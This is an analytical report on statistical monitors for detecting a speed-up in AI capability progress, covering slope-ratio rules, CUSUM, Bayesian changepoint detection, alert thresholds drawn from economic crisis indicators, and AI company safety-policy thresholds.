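The rule detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the rule took almost as long to detect a fourfold or eightfold acceleration as a twofold one.

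The researchers also ran the rule on simulated data with no acceleration. It raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They conclude that an alert from this rule is a reason to investigate and needs support from other evidence. If 38% is the rate for a single test of each series, a monitor that repeats the test with every release would have a higher false-alarm rate.

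### How closely the simulation resembles the real frontier

Some of the settings are realistic. Each model has scores on a quarter of the 30 benchmarks, or 7.5, close to the average of 7.4 in Ho and colleagues' real dataset. The total of 600 models is less realistic. It amounts to 60 a year, whereas Epoch AI's four-year analysis of the ECI used 149 models, or 37 a year. Ho and colleagues also tried other numbers, but the lowest they list, 40 a year, is still above that.

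Since the rule depends mainly on the frontier, the number of records matters more than the number of models. Under the example settings, a rough calculation suggests that about a fifth of the simulated models would set a record, or 11 a year. After the pace doubles, about five records would appear in three months. Epoch AI's series has 17 records in four years, or about one every three months, and even the faster rate since September 2024 gives only about two in that time. A real monitor therefore has less than half as many records as the simulation in the crucial three months after the pace doubles.

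The noise is also somewhat low, with a deviation of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, the 90% intervals imply a typical error of 1.4 points for GPT-5 Pro, which was two months old, and 2.4 points for GPT-5.2, which had just come out. The newest models, which matter most to a monitor, have some of the least certain scores.

Finally, the simulation adds noise to each model's capability independently. It doesn't include companies training towards particular benchmarks, revisions to task sets, or anything else that would shift the scores of all new models in the same direction. The result of two to three months is therefore best read as the delay under favourable conditions.

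### The near miss on real data

When Ho and colleagues applied the rule to real scores, the best breakpoint was in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units per year before the breakpoint to 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. Their alert threshold was 2, so the rule raised no alert.

To reach the threshold, the later slope would have needed to be 0.704. It fell short by 0.015 units a year, which is about 0.4 ECI points a year, or roughly half a point over the year and a half of data after the breakpoint. That is much smaller than the error in any single model's score. Epoch AI later estimated the ratio at 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1, so the data couldn't show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.

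The near miss shows a problem with setting the alert threshold equal to the acceleration one wants to detect. If the true ratio is exactly 2 and the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the estimate will fall short of 2 about half the time, however long monitoring continues. Catching doublings reliably requires a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms.

The historical run also doesn't show when a live monitor would have detected the change, because it used data from well after April 2024. Ten of the 17 records in Epoch AI's table date from 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini, or earlier. If the rule had been applied to those ten that day, the best single break would have been in March 2022, where growth falls from 45 points a year to less than 6, and the result would have indicated a severe slowdown.

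Leaving out the first three records, all from models released before March 2022, reverses the result. The remaining seven start with GPT-3.5, and their best-fitting break is in April 2024, when growth rises from about 4 points a year to 21. The slope ratio is 5.3, far above the threshold.

The first three scores are very uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for DeepMind's Gopher runs from 82 to 110. An analyst in September 2024 could reasonably have chosen either starting date, and that choice would have determined whether there was an alert. The replay is also idealized, because it uses scores that Epoch AI calculated in late 2025.

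The change took longer to confirm with METR's time horizon. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, only the January 2026 update confirmed METR's early hint of a speed-up, ten months after METR first reported it and more than a year after the change.

### The limit set by noise

A short calculation shows how much a few releases can reveal. Suppose four record-setting models come out at months 0, 2, 4 and 6, and each score has an independent error of 1.5 ECI points. The standard error of a fitted slope is

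SE = σ / √(Σ(t_i − t̄)²),

where σ is the error in each score. The average date is month 3, so the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. Dividing by 144 to convert from months to years gives 0.139, whose square root is 0.373. The standard error is 1.5/0.373, or about 4 points a year.

The recent slope is 14.2 points a year. Doubling it would be an increase of three and a half standard errors, while a 1.5-fold acceleration would add 7.1 points a year, less than two standard errors. If the monitor raises an alert when the slope exceeds 20.8 points a year, which gives each test a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will detect a doubling about 97% of the time, a 1.5-fold acceleration 55% of the time, and a 1.25-fold acceleration 22%.

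The same errors made a change harder to detect when progress was slower. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improved by 6.4 points a year, so a doubling of that rate would have added only another 6.4 points a year. A six-month window would have detected the doubling about half the time.

Waiting helps because the later window is longer and contains more models. The table keeps one record every two months. The last column gives the acceleration factor at which the increase equals two standard errors.

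| Time since the change | Records | Standard error (points a year) | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Very large accelerations are visible sooner. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes an alert when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. At that pace, the ECI would gain almost 18 points in three months instead of 3.6. That 14-point difference is nearly seven times the typical error in the gap between two scores.

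When records arrive at a steady rate, the standard error is roughly proportional to σ/L^1.5, where σ is the noise and L is the length of the window. With eight times the noise, the window must therefore be 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long to keep the same precision. This is close to the 4.1-fold delay that Ho and colleagues found when they raised the noise from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline.

A fourfold acceleration adds three times as much to the slope as a twofold one, so by the same reasoning it should take about half as long to detect. The simulations did not show this, possibly because noise rather than the acceleration caused many of the earliest alerts. That explanation would also fit the high rate of false alarms.

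Requiring the new line to start where the old one ended makes the estimate more precise. In the six-month example, if the old trend is known exactly, the standard error falls from 4 points a year to 2.4. But a level shift will then look like a change of slope.

### Adding up small surprises with CUSUM

A rule that tests each gain separately ignores the evidence from several slightly high gains in a row. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of them:

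S = max(0, previous S + gain − expected gain − k).

S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alert when it reaches h. The allowance k keeps S near zero while progress is steady. The maximum stops S from going below zero, so a long slow period can't build up a deficit that hides a later acceleration.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the point where an AI model becomes confident in its answer, and credits the method to a 1954 paper by Page. At each step, the general form of CUSUM adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio to a running total. The ratio is the probability of the new reading if a change has occurred, divided by its probability if none has. For normally distributed errors, this form is equivalent to the rule above with k set to half the increase one wants to detect.

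Suppose the index normally gains 3.75 points a quarter, or 15 a year, and the monitor is meant to detect a doubling to 7.5 points a quarter. The increase is 3.75, and k is half of that, or 1.875. Each quarter, S changes by the gain minus 5.625, which is the normal gain plus k. The invented gains below include random errors of about 2 points, and the true pace doubles after the fourth quarter.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
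|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 7.6 |

In the third quarter, a lucky gain of 6.4 raises S to 0.8, but the next gain brings it back to zero. After the change, S rises every quarter. With h = 2, the alert comes in the sixth quarter, six months after the pace doubled, and with h = 4, it comes three months later. None of the gains in quarters 5 to 7 is large enough to trigger either alert by itself.

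The average run length is the average number of readings before an alert. It should be long when nothing has changed, since any alert is then a false alarm, and short after a real change, when it measures the detection delay. The next table gives approximate values for this example, assuming independent, normally distributed errors of 2 points in the quarterly gains.

| Alert level h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay, pace doubles | Average delay, pace rises 1.5-fold |
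|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 years | 5.5 months | 14 months |
| 4 | 50 years | 8.5 months | 30 months |

Raising h from 2 to 4 delays detection of a doubling in pace by about three months and makes false alarms nearly seven times rarer. Over five years of steady progress, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 49% with h = 2 and 10% with h = 4. These figures account for repeated testing, which is CUSUM's main advantage over a test designed to run once.

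The delay is much longer for a 1.5-fold acceleration because the average gain is then 5.625, exactly the amount the rule subtracts. S therefore has no upward drift, and an alert occurs only when random errors happen to push S high enough. A smaller k would detect such changes sooner, but h would have to be higher to keep false alarms equally rare.

The same rule can be applied to Epoch AI's public scores. Between the end of September 2025 and the end of September 2026, the frontier score rose from 150.0 to about 166, with quarterly gains of 5.1, 1.1, 6.3 and 3.5 points. S stays at zero for two quarters, reaches 0.7 in the third and returns to zero in the fourth. Neither value of h produces an alert, although the last gain combines scores from two editions of the table.

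Irregular releases can cause false alarms in the quarterly version. If no company sets a record for two quarters and the next model then makes up all the missing progress, its gain is 11.25 points, which raises S to 5.6 and triggers an alarm at either level. An analyst can avoid this by updating S only when a record appears and scaling both the expected gain and k to the time since the last record. The expected gain for nine months is then 11.25 points, so the new model adds nothing to S.

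A level shift is harder to handle. If progress is otherwise steady, a one-time jump of 6 points is enough to push S above 4. S then falls by an average of 1.9 points a quarter, whereas after a real doubling it would keep rising at the same average rate. Continuing to update S after an alert therefore helps distinguish the two cases.

The errors in real gains are also not independent. If one quarter's score is too high by chance, that quarter's gain is too large and the next one too small. These errors tend to cancel in the running total, so the average run lengths in the table are only a guide. Three of the four statistical tests that Ho and colleagues ran also rejected the assumption that deviations from their model's fit are normally distributed. If large errors are more common than that assumption allows, false alarms will be too. Both problems can be addressed by simulating the monitor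 with errors resembling those in the real series and choosing h from the results.

### Calculating the probability of a change

Bayesian online changepoint detection calculates the probability that the pace has changed, rather than keeping a running total. The analyst first sets the probability of a change in any given quarter. After each reading, the method reweights every possible date for the latest change, giving more weight to dates that make the reading more likely.

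In a simplified version, the only possible change is a doubling from 3.75 to 7.5 points a quarter. With errors of 2 points, a gain of 7.5 points is about 5.8 times as likely after a doubling as before one. If a change has a 5% chance of occurring in any quarter, the odds before the reading are 0.05 to 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 5.8 gives odds of 0.305, or a probability of 23%.

If the change hasn't happened yet, there is a 5% chance that it will happen before the next reading, so the probability that it has happened by then rises from 23% to 27%. A second gain of 7.5 raises that probability to 68%. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a rarer change.

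| Gains of 7.5 in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a change each quarter | 23% | 68% | 93% | 99% |
| 1% chance of a change each quarter | 6% | 29% | 71% | 93% |

The choice of starting assumption changes the delay by about one quarter here. Past data don't show which value is right. If 2024 was the only change in four years of ECI data, the rate is one in 16 quarters, or about 6% a quarter, but an estimate from a single event is very rough.

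The full method doesn't require the analyst to specify the new pace in advance. It estimates the pace separately for each possible date of change, which takes more data. *Bagel* (2026) offers a faster algorithm for linear models, which an analyst would need to follow a slope. Both Bayesian detection and CUSUM still need a description of normal errors. *gridcp* (2026), a software package for online detection, can control false alarms over an unlimited period, but the guarantee requires the test statistic to follow an exact chi-squared distribution when nothing has changed.

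*gridcp* can also monitor several series at once, such as separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Taking the largest of the individual test statistics works well when only a few series change, so it suits detecting an acceleration confined to software. Adding the statistics together works better when the change is spread across many series.

### Errors that many new models share

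CUSUM and Bayesian detection both treat a run of high readings as evidence of a change because independent errors rarely all point the same way, but errors in measuring AI capability often do. Suppose six new models owe their high scores to the same new benchmark, and the index overestimates the benchmark's difficulty enough to make each model look 2 points too capable. Averaging the six models would reduce the typical error to about 0.8 points if the errors were independent, but because the models share the same error, the average is still 2 points too high.

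An error that grows over time is worse. If companies train increasingly towards the benchmarks in the index, and this adds 1 point a quarter to the frontier's gains, the average time to a false alarm with h = 4 falls from 50 years to about eight. If it adds more than 1.875 points a quarter, S will tend to keep rising as more readings are collected, and the Bayesian probability in the simplified example will approach 100%, even though real progress is as steady as before.

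A second index helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may reflect a shared measurement artefact. On that view, the agreement between the two measures is only weak evidence that capability growth sped up.

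No published monitor of the ECI or the time horizon seems to use CUSUM or Bayesian changepoint detection. Ho and colleagues call their slope-ratio rule ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing methods might be more reliable.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) is the closest application. It used CUSUM to study how models' scores on four benchmarks vary together. The analysis added models one at a time and recalculated how much of the variation a single common factor explained. That share peaked in early 2024 and then declined, and CUSUM also placed the largest deviation in early 2024 (p = 0.004). The analysis was a retrospective test of whether one number describes AI ability well, and it did not measure how fast ability was growing.

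The test also had the problem that consecutive values in the series shared all but one of their data points, and the paper warns that its significance test can mistake a gradual trend for a sudden break. But if the finding is right, a single score began to describe models less well at about the time the ECI's growth rate changed. Some of the apparent acceleration could then come from a change in what the index measures, and neither CUSUM nor the Bayesian method could detect this from the index alone. An analyst would have to refit the index with different benchmarks and check whether the alert remains.

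## Setting the alert threshold: weighing false alarms against misses

How far to trust an alert depends on the monitor's error rates and on how likely a change of pace was beforehand. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled during the period a test covers. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of real doublings and has a false-alarm rate of 38%, the average in the simulations by Ho and colleagues. Out of 100 such periods, 10 contain a real doubling, and 9 of those raise an alert. The other 90 contain no change, but about 34 of them also raise an alert. Only 9 of the 43 alerts, or 21%, are correct.

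Bayes' rule puts the same calculation into a formula:

P = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

P is the probability that an alert is right, p is the starting probability of a doubling, before the test is run, d is the share of doublings the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. When f is 14%, the lowest rate in the simulations, P rises to 42%. The next table uses different values of p.

| Chance of a doubling before the test | Alert is right, f = 38% | Alert is right, f = 14% |
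|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 10% | 21% | 42% |
| 30% | 50% | 73% |

Nobody knows the starting probability well. The previous section's very rough estimate of 6% a quarter comes to a little over 20% a year. The 90% catch rate is also too high for some rules. With an alert threshold of 2, a rule catches only about half of exact doublings, and with d = 50% and f = 38%, an alert is right only 13% of the time.

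The noisy monitor in the first example is much better at ruling out a doubling than at establishing one. No alert occurs in 57 of the 100 periods, and only one of those 57 contains a doubling, so the absence of an alert lowers the probability of a doubling from 10% to just under 2%.

### The cost rule

Whether a 21% chance is enough to act on depends on the response. Let F be the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the extra cost of failing to respond to a real acceleration. If the acceleration is real with probability P, responding has an expected cost of (1 − P)·F and not responding has an expected cost of P·M. Responding is the better choice when P·M is larger than (1 − P)·F, which rearranges to

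P > F / (F + M).

Suppose a missed doubling costs 20 units and a needless investigation costs 1 unit of staff time. If an investigation would lead to the right response, it is worth starting when the probability that the acceleration is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. An alert that is right 21% of the time easily justifies one. A needless halt to training might cost 30 units in lost revenue and ground lost to competitors. Halting would then require a probability above 30/50, or 60%, so even the 42% alert would not justify it. To get from 21% to 60%, the company would need further evidence that is about 5.7 times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't.

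People can agree on the statistics and still disagree about whether to halt. Someone who puts the loss from a missed doubling at 270 units would halt once the probability of a doubling reaches 10%, so either alert would be enough. Someone who puts it at 570 units would halt at 5%. That person should halt without waiting for an alert, because the chance of a doubling was already 10% before the test.

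### From costs to a reading on the monitor

The same losses determine where to put the alert threshold. In the previous section's example, four records over six months gave the new slope a standard error of 4 points a year, assuming independent errors and a known date of change. The next table doubles this to 8 points, as a rough allowance for messier real cases. The old pace is 14.2 points a year, and the chance of a doubling is 10%. The last two columns give the average loss per test from false alarms and misses together, in the invented units.

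| Alert when slope ratio exceeds | False alarms | Doublings caught | Alert is right | Cost if alerts start an investigation | Cost if alerts halt training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 33% | 91% | 23% | 0.48 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | 19% | 81% | 33% | 0.54 | 5.4 |
| 1.75 | 9% | 67% | 45% | 0.74 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4% | 50% | 59% | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| 2.25 | 1% | 33% | 73% | 1.35 | 1.7 |

The best alert threshold for an investigation is an estimated slope ratio of about 1.25, even though the policy threshold, the acceleration people worry about, is 2. For a halt, the best alert threshold is about 2.3. Even with that threshold, the average loss is 1.7 units, compared with 2.0 for a company that never halts, so six months of data hardly help with that decision. An estimated ratio of exactly 2 raises a 10% probability of a doubling to only 35%, because that estimate is only 4.8 times as likely after a doubling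 as under steady growth.

An alert threshold should depend on how much data the estimate uses, because more data change the best threshold as well as the error rates. With a full year of records, the standard error in this example falls to about 3.4 points, and the best threshold for halting drops to 1.65. At that threshold, the monitor catches 93% of doublings and raises a false alarm in 0.3% of steady periods. The extra six months of data make the halting rule reliable, but if the pace has doubled, capability advances as much in those months as it normally would in a year.

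### The noise-to-signal ratio for currency crises

Economists have set thresholds of this kind since the 1990s to warn of currency crises, in which a country's currency collapses or its central bank rapidly loses foreign reserves. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading indicators of currency crises* proposed watching several indicators, such as exports and the exchange rate. When an indicator crosses its threshold, it signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

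*Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) describes how the method sets each threshold as a percentile of the indicator's history in that country. A threshold at the 80th percentile of credit growth, for example, produces a signal whenever credit growth is in the top 20% of the country's readings. A computer tries different percentiles and keeps the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, f/d in the notation above. An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of 1. Ho and colleagues' average false-alarm rate of 38%, combined with a 90% catch rate, gives a ratio of 0.38/0.90 = 0.42.

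How often a signal is right depends on how common the event is, as well as on the noise-to-signal ratio. Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000), in *Early Warning System*, applied the method to 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. Stock prices had a ratio of 0.46 for both, but a currency crisis followed 48% of their signals and a banking crisis only 23%, because banking crises were much rarer. Similarly, if lasting accelerations in AI progress turn out to be rare, a smaller share of a monitor's alerts would be right at any given ratio.

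Minimizing the noise-to-signal ratio can also push the threshold so high that the monitor almost never gives an alert. In the table above, that ratio falls from 0.36 at a slope ratio of 1.25 to 0.04 at a slope ratio of 2.25, where the monitor misses two thirds of doublings.

Berg and Pattillo set the method's thresholds using data up to April 1995, then tested it on the period from May 1995 to December 1997, which included the Asian financial crisis. They counted an alarm whenever the indicators together implied a crisis probability above 25%. Of 83 monthly alarms, 52 were false. Alarms occurred in only 31 of the 122 months that were followed by a crisis within two years. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the months without one, so the system was only slightly better than guessing. Raising the cut-off to 50% left six alarms, five of them correct, but missed 96% of the pre-crisis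 months.

Someone setting the thresholds in April 1997, just before the crisis in Thailand, could have used readings only up to April 1995, because it takes two years to find out whether a signal was right. Scoring an alert about AI progress has a similar lag, because results from later models are needed to tell whether a burst of progress was a lasting change in slope.

### A loss function for the policymaker

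Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, chose thresholds by weighing the two errors explicitly. They wanted to warn central banks, up to six quarters ahead, of booms in share and property prices that would end in a serious economic slowdown. Their loss function is

L = θ·(1 − d) + (1 − θ)·f,

where θ is the weight on missed booms. A central bank that ignores the indicator can always achieve a loss equal to the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, by never reacting or by always reacting. An indicator's usefulness is how far it reduces the loss below that.

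One of the best of Alessi and Detken's 89 indicators measured how far private credit across 18 countries had risen above its trend. It caught 82% of the quarters before costly booms and gave false alarms in 32% of the others. With equal weights, the loss is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.25. Ignoring the indicator gives a loss of 0.5, so its usefulness, the difference between the two, is 0.25. If θ, the weight on misses, is 0.2, the same threshold gives a loss of 0.29, compared with 0.2 from ignoring the indicator. A stricter threshold would help, but Alessi and Detken found that no indicator was much use to a policymaker who cared much more about one kind of error than the other.

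By this measure, a monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 38% false-alarm rate looks respectable. With equal weights its usefulness is 0.26, slightly better than the credit indicator. But equal weights on the two error rates are not equal costs. The weight has to reflect how often each error can occur as well as how much it costs:

θ / (1 − θ) = p·M / ((1 − p)·F).

If the chance of a doubling is 10%, θ = 0.5 means that a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. With the invented costs, θ is 0.69 for an investigation and 0.07 for a halt. The value for a halt is so close to 0 that acting on alerts is hardly better than ignoring the monitor, which is why the halting column showed so little gain.

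Alessi and Detken thought central bankers usually put more weight on false alarms than on misses, partly because they can soften a crash afterwards and partly because the public would blame them for ending a boom needlessly. Even a correct warning might bring criticism, since nobody sees the crash the bank prevented. An AI company that halted training would have the same difficulty proving it had been right.

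### The Sahm rule and its 2024 signal

The Sahm rule is a simple test for the start of a US recession. In *Direct stimulus payments to individuals*, the economist Claudia Sahm set it to trigger when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low in the previous 12 months. She designed it to start automatic payments to households, worth 0.7% of GDP in total. She told MIT Sloan that responses to recessions should depend on "economic conditions, not politics".

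In July 2024 the three-month average of the unemployment rate reached 4.13%, 0.53 points above its low of 3.60%, according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*. This triggered the rule, but by April 2026 the committee that dates US recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025. On the day of the signal, Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm herself didn't think a recession was under way.

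The margin was only 0.03 points. The encyclopedia article *Sahm rule* mentions an analyst who calculated the unemployment rate to more decimal places and got 0.49, below the threshold. A more important cause was that a rise in the measure no longer meant the same thing. A few days earlier, with the reading at 0.43, Fortune (2024) had reported Sahm's view that shifts in the labour supply from the pandemic and immigration were making the labour market look weaker than it was. Unemployment can rise because employers cut jobs or because more people start looking for work, and the rule was based on recessions in which it rose mainly because of job losses. A capability index has the same problem when new benchmarks or training methods change what its score reflects.

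A false alarm matters more when it automatically triggers an expensive response. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024), a think tank critical of automatic stimulus, pointed to several bills in Congress that would have triggered stimulus benefits immediately, given unemployment conditions at the time.

Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* argues that people usually build Sahm rules to avoid false positives, so some risk of recession remains while the reading is below the threshold. That makes the rules better for responding to a recession than for preventing one. A monitor of AI progress that almost never gives a false alarm would likewise confirm an acceleration only well after it had started.

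### Calibrating on a single acceleration

The same formulas can be applied to AI, but most of the historical data they need doesn't exist. Alessi and Detken had data on 24 costly booms, and Kaminsky's *Currency and Banking Crises* (2000) covered 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises. Even so, Alessi and Detken chose their percentiles with hindsight, because choosing them in real time would have required at least one earlier boom in each country. The ECI and time-horizon data cover one apparent acceleration, in 2024.

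We can infer very little about a monitor's catch rate from one success. A monitor that catches only 5% of accelerations would have had a 5% chance of catching the only one on record. If the monitor had caught 24 out of 24, a true catch rate below 88% would be hard to believe.

Berg and Pattillo warn that with few crises and many possible predictors, a search can easily find a rule that explains the past by luck. Tuning an alert threshold to the 2024 acceleration carries the same risk. Ho and colleagues' main analysis gave a slope ratio of 1.95, so an analyst might lower the threshold from 2 to 1.9 and claim that the monitor now works. But when they included their sparse data from before 2023, the estimate fell to about 1.7, and even the lower threshold would have missed the event. The next acceleration may also look different from the one in 2024, when a new way of training models arrived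 within a few months. A feedback loop in AI research, for example, could raise the pace gradually.

A warning system can also change the behaviour it measures. Berg and Pattillo note that policymakers tend to guard against the last crisis, so a warning system might stop working once people know about it. An AI company could delay a release or publish fewer benchmark scores to avoid triggering an expensive automatic response.

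Analysts can estimate false alarms more reliably than misses, because they can simulate any number of steady series with realistic errors. A sensible approach is to set the alert threshold from the simulated false-alarm rate and the cost of the response. Analysts can then vary the assumed size and shape of an acceleration to see what the monitor would miss, and keep 2024 as a check on the result.

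### Graded alerts

Each response has its own cost, so each can have its own threshold. In the six-month example, a slope ratio of 1.25 justifies an investigation. If tightening security needlessly would cost 5 units, the cost rule requires a probability of 5/25, or 20%, which corresponds to a slope ratio of about 1.75. A halt requires a ratio of about 2.3. Sahm's proposal also used graded thresholds, with a first payment at a rise of 0.5 points and further payments in later years only if the total rise reached 2 points.

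In the CUSUM figures from the previous section, an alert level of 2 detected a doubling after 5.5 months on average, with a false alarm every 7.5 years. A level of 4 took 8.5 months, with a false alarm every 50 years. A company could start an investigation at the lower level and reserve costly measures for the higher one. It would then have about three months to investigate before the second alert, but it would also run a needless investigation every seven or eight years.

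The costly measures still come late. At the doubled pace, they begin after 8.5 months, which is equivalent to 17 months of normal progress. The first alert comes after the equivalent of 11 months. The company can use the gap, equivalent to half a year of normal progress, only if it prepares the costly measures during the investigation.

### Requiring persistence over several releases

An analyst can also wait for later releases to confirm an alert, or require several measures to agree. If the errors are independent, the arithmetic is the same for both methods. In the next table, each test catches 90% of doublings and has a 38% false-alarm rate, and the chance of a doubling is again 10%.

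| Rule | False alarms | Doublings caught | Alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 38% | 90% | 21% |
| Two out of two | 14% | 81% | 38% |
| Three out of three | 5% | 73% | 60% |
| At least two out of three | 32% | 97% | 25% |
| At least one out of two | 62% | 99% | 15% |

Repeating the test after the next record improves reliability much less than the second row suggests, because nearly all of the data are the same. Suppose the second test repeats a false alarm 80% of the time and a correct alert 95% of the time. A double alert would then be right 24% of the time, barely more than the 21% for a single alert. With a record every seven weeks, waiting for the second test delays the alert by about 1.6 months.

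A better version uses only models released after the first alert. A one-time jump that caused the alert then drops out of the calculation, and the errors are closer to independent. But estimating a new slope takes several records. If those take six months to accumulate and the first alert came after two or three, the total delay is eight or nine months. At the doubled pace, that is 16 to 18 months of normal progress.

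Measuring over a long window is another way to require persistence. Forethought's warning triggers on three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, or on one year's worth in six months if AI is very likely the cause. If the pace of progress suddenly doubles, the first version takes 18 months to trigger and the second takes six. If the pace suddenly triples, the first takes nine months and the second takes three.

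The long window can trigger too late when acceleration is gradual. Suppose the pace doubles smoothly every 12 months. It reaches three times its old value, the level Forethought considers very dangerous, after 19 months. The six-month version triggers after about 15 months, when the pace is 2.4 times the old one. The 18-month version triggers after about 20 months, when the pace is 3.2 times the old one. Good evidence that AI is the cause would bring the warning forward by about five months in this case.

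Requiring a signal to persist doesn't prevent every false alarm. Many people treat two successive quarters of falling GDP as a sign of recession. The Big Picture's *Thinking About the Sahm Rule…* (2024) describes a recent case in which US GDP fell for two quarters without an official recession, for the first time since 1947. Swings in trade and inventories had depressed GDP in both quarters. Similarly, one flawed benchmark can inflate the scores of several AI models in a row.

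### Requiring agreement between measures

Kaminsky's results support watching several indicators at once. Most of the crises she studied came when several parts of an economy were already in trouble, and almost none followed a single bad shock. Her best composite indicator weighted each indicator by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio, so those with a better record counted more.

An acceleration in AI progress could begin in software and reach other fields later, so a rule that required agreement across all fields would miss its first stage. The capability index and the time horizon also share some errors. If half of the index's false alarms come from problems that affect both measures, and the rest are independent, the chance that a joint alert is correct falls from 38% to 26%.

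Requiring both measures to agree also delays the alert until the later one speeds up. In 2024, METR's time horizon sped up six months later than the ECI and by less, so a rule requiring both to grow at 1.5 times their old pace would never have triggered. The delay could be longer if METR hasn't yet measured the newest models. If the pace of progress has doubled, each month of delay allows two months' worth of progress at the old pace instead of one.

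A combined measure can still trigger earlier than a single one if it is less noisy, because less noise allows a lower threshold. Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez combined unemployment with job vacancies, and their rule usually triggers earlier than the Sahm rule. An AI warning system could similarly combine the strength of the evidence from each measure, so that a very strong signal in one could make up for a moderate signal in another. The threshold could be set by simulating errors that the measures share.

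### Fixing the rule in advance

An analyst who can choose the test after seeing the data will produce more false alarms, perhaps without intending to. Suppose three defensible versions of a test have independent errors and a 14% false-alarm rate each. The chance that at least one gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. If the analyst accepts an alert from any of them, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 42% to 23%. An analyst who would rather not see an alert can instead require all three versions to agree, which lowers the catch rate from 90% to 73%.

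Writing the rule down beforehand removes this freedom and adds no delay. It may even save time by preventing arguments over whether an alert counts. If the pace has doubled, a company that argues for three months will make six months' worth of normal progress in that time.

But a fixed rule can't adapt when its measure stops working. Sahm could explain in July 2024 why the unemployment figures were misleading, but an automatic payment would have gone out anyway. Forethought's proposal deals with this by setting only the first step in advance. A company that sees the 18-month speed-up would commit to pausing at least temporarily while it works out whether AI is the cause and whether the pace will slow again. Under the cost rule, even a temporary pause needs stronger evidence than an investigation, so the owner of a noisy monitor should commit to investigating first.

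For the ECI, such a rule would specify the benchmark set, the models that count, the baseline period and the alert level for each response. It would require the analyst to recalculate old and new growth on the same edition of the index. It could give an independent reviewer perhaps four weeks to cancel an alert for a documented measurement fault, after which the response would begin unless the alert had been cancelled. If the rule requires confirmation from METR, it also needs a date after which the ECI alert is sufficient by itself. Otherwise, a missing measurement could block the response indefinitely.

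## Thresholds in company safety policies and how one was tested in 2026

Some AI companies' safety policies set a threshold for how much AI progress would have to speed up before the company treated the speed itself as a danger. The threshold refers to the real pace of progress, which nobody can observe directly, so the company also needs a monitor to estimate it. Anthropic has published readings from its monitor since April 2026, covering a large jump in capability and the five months after it.

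### What the policies count as too fast

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the threshold for automated research in version 3.1 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which a model can meet in either of two ways. The first is that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress rises dramatically because AI has automated research, for example by doubling, which Anthropic also describes as compressing two years of progress into one.

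The threshold for replacing staff concerns a model's level of ability. In September, Anthropic defined a competitive cost as one within a factor of five. It also estimated that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test in which models look for the causes of real faults that Anthropic's engineers had solved.

The doubling threshold applies to the rate of progress. Anthropic wants it to catch the early stage of a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast, so it counts only the acceleration caused by AI, not by more staff, better tools or more computing power. Anthropic also does not treat a doubling of staff or productivity as a doubling of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It expects that doubling the pace would take far more than twice the effort.

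The card's wording specifies no baseline year or minimum duration, although the test in Anthropic's later cards is for a "sustained" doubling. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the September card, describes a soft commitment to particular responses if the threshold is crossed.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational advance in models, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and the faster pace lasts for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company announced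 a revision of the framework in August 2026.

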